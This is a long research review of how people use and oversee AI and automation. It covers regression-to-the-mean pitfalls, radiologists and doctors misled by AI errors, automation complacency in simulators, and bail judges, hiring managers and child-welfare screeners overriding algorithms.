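Comparisons of how much strong and weak performers gain from AI are easy to get wrong because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each average 10 errors per 100 X-rays. In a test without AI, one is unlucky and makes 13 errors, while the other is lucky and makes 7. With AI, each makes 9. The AI has actually reduced each radiologist's average by one error, but it appears to have prevented four errors by the "weaker" radiologist and caused two more by the "stronger" one.

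The problem arises because the same lucky or unlucky score enters the calculation twice, as the measure of skill and as the starting point for the gain. If u is a person's measured error rate without AI, a is their measured error rate with it, and e is the part of u due to luck, the slope linking gain to unaided error is

slope = [Cov(true gain, true u) + Var(e)] / [Var(true u) + Var(e)]

Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. If true gains are unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive. In that case, if luck accounts for half of the variance in measured error, the slope is 0.5, so people who make two more errors seem to avoid one more error by using AI.

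The usual protection is to split the sample, using some cases to measure a person's skill and others to measure the gain. Bad luck on the first set then does not systematically inflate the gain on the second. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. When they used the same X-rays for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of improvement, a highly significant result. With separate X-rays, the link was no longer statistically significant.

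Splitting leaves a smaller problem, because luck still adds error to the measure of skill and makes any real link look weaker than it is. Yu and colleagues corrected for this too. Caplin and colleagues avoided the main bias from the start by measuring ability on 80 photographs and the AI's effect on the other 80, with a comparison group that never saw the AI.

Some forms of splitting work better than others. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter* (2026), 38 children created stories with and without AI, and those whose unaided stories were worse improved much more with AI (a correlation of −0.73 between starting score and gain). As a check, the researchers used one set of raters for the starting score and another for the gain. This reduces the influence of a harsh rater, but a child who had a bad idea for the unaided story would still seem to benefit from AI, because both sets of raters judged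 that story.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

Yu and colleagues used Collab-CXR, a public dataset from an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal and others asked professional radiologists to read old chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI did not improve performance on average. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked how much these overlapped with their own readings.

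The 140 radiologists in Yu and colleagues' analysis gave probabilities for 15 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. Their error was the distance between their probability and the average given by five experienced chest radiologists. Some became more accurate with AI and others less accurate, but neither their unaided error nor their years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools consistently predicted which. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

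The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the experts' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by about 17 points, although this figure comes from only 371 predictions. Large AI errors could therefore badly mislead skilled professionals, but the analysis doesn't show whether the more skilled radiologists resisted them better.

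Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the dataset using Caplin and colleagues' measures of ability and calibration. He included all 227 radiologists and counted an assessment as accurate if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. To guard against regression to the mean, he measured each radiologist's traits on all the patients except the one whose unaided result was used to calculate the gain from AI.

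Average accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points, or one more correct assessment in about 190. The gain was 0.685 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of unaided accuracy and 0.493 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration.

These differences are tiny compared with those in the photograph experiment, but large relative to the average gain. By these estimates, a radiologist with average calibration whose accuracy was one standard deviation below average would gain about 1.2 points, while one whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.2. The estimates are little help in predicting the gain for any single patient, since measured gains had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across radiologist-patient pairs.

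The next table shows how the estimates change with the method. "Uncertain" again marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Analysis | Radiologists | Link with accuracy | Link with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 227 | −0.685 | +0.493 |
| Accuracy only | 227 | −0.339 (uncertain) | not included |
| Calibration only | 227 | not included | −0.009 (uncertain) |
| Different X-rays with and without AI | 159 | −0.748 (uncertain) | +0.481 (uncertain) |
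| Same X-rays with and without AI | 68 | −0.569 | +0.515 |
| Subsample of 140 | 140 | −0.431 (uncertain) | +0.337 (uncertain) |
| Equal weight for each radiologist | 227 | −0.704 | +0.501 (uncertain) |
| Another measure of calibration | 227 | −0.655 | +0.363 (uncertain) |

Calibration on its own did not predict gains. When Martin compared radiologists of similar accuracy, the better-calibrated ones gained more from AI. Across all radiologists, however, the results imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the better-calibrated radiologists were mostly the more accurate ones, who had less to gain, and this offset the benefit of calibration. A hospital that gave AI to its best-calibrated radiologists without considering their accuracy could expect no extra benefit.

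Martin reports 15 alternative versions of the main analysis, including some not shown here. The link with calibration loses statistical significance in nine of them, and the link with accuracy in three. Both links keep the same direction throughout, and several versions use far fewer radiologists, so the loss of significance is not strong evidence against either link. But the clearest result for calibration in any single design comes from 35 radiologists who saw the AI's predictions only when they read the same X-rays a second time, so some of their improvement may have come from the second reading itself.

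Martin is also one of Caplin's coauthors, and he did not preregister the reanalysis (commit publicly to a method beforehand). His findings don't contradict those of Yu and colleagues, who measured error differently and did not account for calibration. In the subsample of 140, which may match their sample, he found no significant link with either trait.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

If the link with calibration is real, self-knowledge helps people use AI in a way that skill alone does not. But average calibration measures only part of self-knowledge. Emma, for example, has a perfect calibration score but can't tell which of her guesses to doubt.

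Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured metacognitive sensitivity, the correlation between how confident a person is in each answer and whether that answer is right. They asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and to rate their confidence. Participants then saw the judgment and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. The researchers simulated the advisers by matching them to each participant and then altering them, for example by making one 20 points more accurate.

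For every trial, the researchers calculated the best final answer the participant could have given with the information available. People with higher metacognitive sensitivity came closer to this ideal, even after the researchers accounted for their skill at the task. Overconfident people did worse and tended to give the advice too little weight. Both findings concern the use of advice in general, but they are better evidence than a simple comparison of gains because the ideal accounted for each person's own accuracy.

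The third of participants who used advice best gained 13 points of accuracy on average, while the worst third gained at most 2 points with most advisers. With the adviser that was less accurate than the participants, the best third gained 7 points and the worst third lost 4. These figures don't show the effect of self-knowledge, because the researchers grouped people by how well they used the advice.

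In the second of the two experiments, 43 participants saw their own average past accuracy and confidence, along with the adviser's, before each round. They were less overconfident than participants in the first experiment, but their overall use of advice was not measurably better. They still moved only about a third of the way towards the adviser's answer, although the advisers were on average as accurate as they were.

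Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own work. In the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who declined the AI's advice were more confident in themselves when their plans were more complete. Among people who relied on the advice, confidence was unrelated to the quality of the plan. The participants chose whether to take advice, so those who relied on it may have been worse judges of their own work to begin with. If relying on the advice is what weakened the link, a calibration test taken without AI could overstate how well people will know their own limits once they start using it.

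## Simulator studies of people monitoring automation

In the experiments described so far, participants judged one AI answer at a time. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been running a different kind of experiment for much longer. Their participants sit at a simulated cockpit, control room or drone station, watch an automated system that usually works, and have to notice for themselves when it fails. People with better working memory and attention tend to do better in these simulators, but there is much less evidence that any trait predicts who catches the failures.

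Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, so the operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks. One is to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced.

### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice too much weight in a decision instead of looking for other information. Both can lead to errors of omission, such as when a pilot overlooks an engine fault because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, without checking the gauges. Planted errors in chatbot experiments mostly test for errors of commission. One exception is the step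 that Colombatto and colleagues removed from their event plans, since users could go wrong only by failing to add it.

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. If a fault shows on a display for 20 seconds and the operator glances at that display once a minute, they will miss two-thirds of such faults. But once a minute may be the right rate if other instruments matter more, so some researchers compare how often operators look at a display with how often they ideally should.

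Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. People who also had manual tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Experience therefore does not make people immune to either problem, though experts may still be less prone to them than beginners.

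The review attributes both problems to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. If so, no personality questionnaire should predict complacency very well, because the same person may watch the automation closely on a quiet day and hardly at all on a busy one.

### When failures are rare

Attention also fades with time, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) notes that military drone missions are often monotonous and cites an experiment in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated task of about 32 minutes.

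Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed twice, with one miss and one false alarm. 34% of people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. A false alarm gives the operator something to check, but the display looks normal after a miss.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) had already found this imbalance with less reliable automation. The 96 participants watched displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They caught roughly the same share of failures on every display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost equally among the displays. Foroughi and colleagues think people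 form one level of trust for the whole system. A chatbot user who trusted every part of its output equally would check its legal citations no more carefully than its spelling.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an automation conundrum in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. The equal detection rates seem to conflict with this, but the conundrum concerns the reliability of a whole system, and these participants watched reliable and unreliable displays side by side. If they trusted the system as a whole, its average reliability may have determined how closely they watched all three displays.

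In the experiment with near-perfect automation, trust rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. This supports the objection that Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task.

Rare failures also make it hard to measure who is good at catching them. Each participant in that experiment had only one miss to catch, scored yes or no. Suppose people's true chance of catching a miss averages 34%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and some trait has a correlation of 0.5 with that chance. Real differences between people would account for only 10% of the variance in scores, and the trait's correlation with the scores would be 0.5 × √0.10, or about 0.16. With six misses per person, it would be about 0.32. Adding failures improves the measurement, but the automation is then no longer near-perfect, and people who are good at catching frequent failures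 may not be good at catching rare ones.

### Questionnaires about trust in machines

Researchers began looking for a complacent type of person in the early 1990s. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire on "complacency potential", a general tendency to monitor automation too little. One item was about whether people felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Such items measure trust in particular machines more than willingness to monitor them, and some of the machines, such as video recorders, are no longer in use. A newer version instead covers people's attitudes to monitoring automation when they are busy.

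In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen studied a broader trait, the propensity to trust machines. A later questionnaire on this trait includes the statement "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." Measuring the trait separates the trust people bring to a new machine from the trust they develop by using it, a distinction that Shaw and Nave's three-item scale could not make.

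In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) measured beliefs about how automation works in general. One part of their scale covers high expectations. The other covers the belief that automation is either perfect or useless, with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." People who held this all-or-none belief lost more trust after an error.

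An all-or-none thinker who loses trust after one obvious mistake may reject the machine's right answers along with its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the all-or-none belief would then change the person's threshold for accepting advice without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The US Air Force is interested in these scales because it has to choose people to operate automated aircraft. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Air Force's research laboratory, pooled the available studies of traits and automation. People with high expectations of automation reported moderately more trust in the systems they used, while the all-or-none belief had almost no link with trust overall. These estimates came from a single research group. Although the first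 questionnaire had appeared 27 years earlier, Brady and colleagues found too few comparable studies to estimate how any trait relates to complacency itself.

### Working memory and attention

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin tested whether this ability matters more when automation fails. They varied whether the automation was right and how much of the task it took over. More automation helped people when it was right and harmed them when it was wrong, especially those with lower working memory. People with lower working memory also trusted the automation more. One possible explanation is that they could not keep enough of the raw information in mind to see that it contradicted the automation.

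In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center timed how quickly 85 students responded to two failures in a row, the first in the autopilot, as they monitored displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. Some people concentrate on the first problem and respond late to the next, a delay known as cognitive lock-up. According to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, Jipp found that this delay was related to both working memory and the ability to sustain attention. Responding to a second failure, when the operator already has reason to doubt the system, is a different skill from noticing the first.

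*Paying Attention to Trust* describes the evidence for a link with working memory as mixed and turns to attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest. Burgoyne et al. (2025) discuss research on whether attention control explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If it does, part of the link between fluid intelligence and overriding in the Wharton experiments could be due to attention control.

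The table shows the average correlations that Brady and colleagues found. The middle column covers vigilance tests and similar monitoring tasks.

| Trait | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Self-reported attention control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Fluid intelligence | no studies found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
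| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Spatial ability had the strongest link with performance, at 0.52, probably because so many of the simulators involve maps and moving vehicles.

A correlation of 0.43 means that working memory accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. That is a lot for a single trait, but the outcome is overall performance while using automation, including when the automation was right. Someone can score well by finding targets quickly and still miss every failure. The meta-analysis has no figure for fluid intelligence, so it can neither support nor contradict the strong link Shaw and Nave found.

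More conscientious people tended to catch more errors, but the correlation of 0.26 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42). Brady and colleagues also cite an experiment in which conscientious people relied less on automation under heavy workload and performed worse, and suggest that such people may prefer to do the work themselves even when the automation is accurate and time is short.

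### Tiredness and workload

Whether someone catches a failure also depends on their state at the time. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. The automation failed on six of 30 potential collisions. For half of the students, it changed the aircraft's altitude by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to decide what to do. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

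When students' workload or fatigue rose above their own average, they prevented fewer of the collisions the automation missed. Students who were more tired than others also prevented fewer. Students who had to make the decisions themselves responded to the missed conflicts faster than those whose automation acted alone.

Unexpectedly, students prevented more of the missed collisions when their trust rose above their own average, whereas in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had led to slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency. Perhaps trust rises when a session is going well, and a student who is managing the traffic easily has attention to spare for a failure. Changes within one person, however, are weak evidence of whether trusting people catch fewer errors than distrustful people do.

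### Searching with an AI's help

Visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, falls between monitoring a system and judging its advice. In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025) had people look for a letter T among Ls and gave them an AI's recommendation on whether one was there. They also measured trust in automation, need for cognition and personality. Their conference abstract reports no results.

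The design is useful because the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to each person's. In the photograph experiment by Caplin and colleagues, weaker participants could improve a lot by copying an AI that was more accurate than they were. Copying a matched AI every time brings no improvement on average, so any improvement has to come from combining the two judgments well. However, better searchers also get a better AI, so a trait correlated with search skill could predict reliance simply because the AI's advice was more accurate.

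Task difficulty, as well as the person, affects how much people rely on automation. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people who had to categorise shapes sought automated help more often on difficult tasks, and the help influenced them more. An unreliable aid could then hinder them. Users who most need help may therefore be the most exposed to the aid's errors, whatever their general attitude to automation.

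### From control rooms to chatbots

Divided attention explains much of the complacency in simulators, but it can't explain why people follow a chatbot's wrong answers in the laboratory. Shaw and Nave's participants had one puzzle to solve at a time, yet when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still usually followed it. They presumably looked at the answer and didn't notice it was wrong. At work, people often use chatbots while busy with something else, so they may overlook some errors and be persuaded by others. People could therefore override fewer errors at work than in experiments without distractions.

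They could also be too optimistic because planted errors are so common. In most of the chatbot experiments, roughly half of the advice was wrong. Someone who checks hundreds of routine AI summaries, only a few of which contain a mistake, is more like the people watching near-perfect automation. Fatigue and the ability to sustain attention would probably matter more in that work than in a session of seven puzzles, but this is a guess until someone measures these traits in people who do it.

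Other findings are less likely to carry over. Spatial ability helps people monitor a map of moving aircraft, but there is little reason to expect it to help them check a paragraph of legal advice. Simulator operators have also usually learned to do the task by hand, and the evidence they need is on their screens. A chatbot user may have neither the skill nor the evidence. A chatbot's answer can also come with an argument, unlike a gauge reading. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot's arguments changed many more minds than bare hints did.

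AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own are closer to the automation in the simulators. Their users watch a process that mostly works and may have to step in after a long period of doing nothing. Users can check a wrong step that an agent reports, but a step it leaves out is like an automation miss, which most people in the experiment with near-perfect automation failed to catch.

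## Doctors, judges and hiring managers: planted errors and real decision records

Most people in the simulator and chatbot experiments were students or volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. Professionals have usually trained for years on the kind of case the AI is judging, which should make its errors easier to spot. Experiments with doctors suggest that experience helps, but that even very experienced doctors accept many wrong suggestions. Records of real decisions suggest that judges and hiring managers often make a decision worse when they overrule an algorithm.

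### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

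| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. They were therefore better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls discrimination, and not just more suspicious of the AI.

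The AI in this experiment was fake and was wrong unusually often. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated those 12 without one. If the 12 were hard to rate, the radiologists would have made some of the errors even without the AI.

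*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, tested ten readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool whose errors were real, not planted. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Eye tracking showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often when they had the AI.

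The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On healthy mammograms that the tool had marked as suspicious, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. One possible explanation is that the marks came with scores, and low scores reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the tool, but only two did so after the tool had marked three areas with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100.

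Another explanation is that readers with the tool wanted more evidence before calling any mammogram suspicious. A shift in their threshold just large enough to explain the change on the false alarms would also have cut their detection of the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%. This rough calculation from medians suggests that such a shift could account for more than half of the loss. The rest would come from the AI's failure to mark those cancers. People watching near-perfect automation in a simulator also overlooked its misses more often than its false alarms.

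### Experience in other specialties

How often doctors follow wrong AI advice varies between studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes an experiment in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a link with experience. Doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from a fictitious AI that was right 86% of the time. Students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow its wrong advice. They were also the most likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when its advice was right.

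Doctors can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions were more likely to fix a non-expert's mistake than an expert's.

The strongest claim that expertise protects against AI errors comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wide range of skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions lowered the public's accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation the AI gave, but had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.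 *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall".

However, the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Their task was so difficult that without AI they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. A physician who was already wrong could switch to the AI's wrong answer without losing accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They called participants "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. Deferential physicians had been less accurate before seeing the AI's advice and scored lower on a critical-thinking questionnaire (p = 0.028). This is one of the few results linking a thinking trait in professionals to their use of AI, but the definition of "deferential"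 makes it hard to interpret. Each participant usually saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of those cases right, would still count as deferential about three times in four. Better diagnosticians are less likely to be classed as deferential, so the questionnaire may have predicted diagnostic skill rather than resistance to AI.

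### Flawed chatbot advice for doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Reviewers graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

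Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. A flawed recommendation probably lowered scores by much more than that, because the second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If the flawed recommendations account for the whole difference, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

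Consulting ChatGPT was optional, as in the Wharton experiments. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only the doctors who consulted it, those doctors' scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points. The errors did a great deal of harm even though all of the doctors had taken the course, and the trial can't show whether the course reduced that harm.

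### Outcomes that nobody sees

Real decision records contain no planted errors, so researchers must judge whether an override was right from what happened afterwards. They often know only the outcome of the option the decision-maker chose.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before their trials. The judge releases 90 of them, 12 of whom commit a new offence or miss a court date, and jails the other 10. Those 10 overrides could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 10 cases of misconduct, depending on what the defendants would have done if released. The records would look the same whatever the number, because a person in jail can't miss a court date.

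Researchers can't assume that the 10 resemble the 90, because the judge presumably picked them for a reason that may not be in the data. The judge may have had better information than the algorithm, such as a report that a defendant had threatened a witness. Prejudice against the defendant may also have distorted the judge's decision, or the judge may have different values and simply be stricter than the people who designed the algorithm.

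### Bail judges and the algorithm they overruled

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided much of this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. Before each decision, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

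By law, these judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. The researchers measured each judge's effect on accuracy as

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's choices lead to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, the judge is worse than the algorithm at picking whom to release. Because the release rates are the same, strictness doesn't count against a judge.

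The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers also had to estimate what those people would have done. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all judges saw a similar mix of defendants, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. With nobody in jail, no outcomes are unseen, so the height of the line at that point, 14.7%, estimates the misconduct rate for all defendants.

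They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate that would result from following the algorithm at different release rates. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues use it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more people per 1,000 released who missed a court date or were arrested again.

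The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. Another of their comparisons also suggests that judges chose poorly. The defendants they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, which would mean that judges tended to jail the safer ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

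The method assumes that judges want only to prevent misconduct, but they may have other motives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Perhaps a judge who followed the algorithm expects less blame if the defendant reoffends.

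Different priorities probably don't explain the main result, though. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent offences and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

### What separated the better judges

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after adjustment for statistical noise. This is better evidence of a lasting difference between people than a single chatbot session can provide.

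The data were too noisy to rank individual judges reliably, so the researchers separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. They call the two groups low-skill and high-skill, though some of the high-skill judges may also have done worse. On average, the low-skill group raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 points and the high-skill group lowered it by 1.5.

The high-skill judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a background as a prosecutor did not reliably predict a judge's group either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that result only just reached statistical significance, and one such result among eight characteristics could easily turn up by chance.

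The high-skill and low-skill judges used the information in the algorithm's scores in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They paid less attention to warnings that did predict it, such as a note that the defendant posed a threat to others. They also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score, while the high-skill judges more often required supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol.

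Low-skill judges also reacted more to recent events. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while out on bail, the release rate in unrelated cases over the judge's next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points for low-skill judges and hardly changed for high-skill judges. In a survey about cash bail decisions, low-skill judges gave much more weight than high-skill judges to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

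Experience was linked to better decisions among the radiologists but not among the judges, perhaps because radiologists get better feedback. A radiologist can often find out from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right, while a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. But even good feedback may not be enough. The 2026 study *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

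### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to call-centre work or data entry. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers about skills, personality and work scenarios into a green, yellow or red score. The companies encouraged managers to consider the score but let them hire anyone.

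The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these companies because half the workers left within about 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired before. Among people who had left by the end of the study, those with green scores had stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow scores, who had stayed 18 days longer than those with red scores.

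In hiring, the unseen outcomes are those of applicants who were never hired, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers instead of applicants. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow-scored applicant over a green one, or a red-scored applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for productivity, since exceptions were not linked to higher output per hour at the companies that recorded it.

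The main weakness is that the data don't record job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an override even though the manager followed the test. Locations that struggle to attract good applicants might also struggle to keep staff, which would make exceptions look more harmful than they are. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit this problem. Their result is also an average across managers, so some of the 445 may have been as good at making exceptions as the best bail judges.

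### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

Sometimes a technical fault produces the kind of errors an experimenter would plant on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced an algorithm that gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault gave the algorithm some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's data, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

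The workers relied on more than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. For calls that should have been in the highest risk category, they investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low.

The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The system labelled the highest-scoring calls as "mandatory" investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label. Workers rejected it for 34% of all calls that had the label and 43% of those labelled by mistake. They showed little sign of correcting overestimates when the displayed score was lower.

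This looks much better than the doctors' performance with planted errors, but a "right" score here is only what the algorithm would have produced without the fault, and that score could still have been wrong about the child. The researchers checked what happened after investigations and found that the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of other families in that range. There is no such check for calls that nobody investigated.

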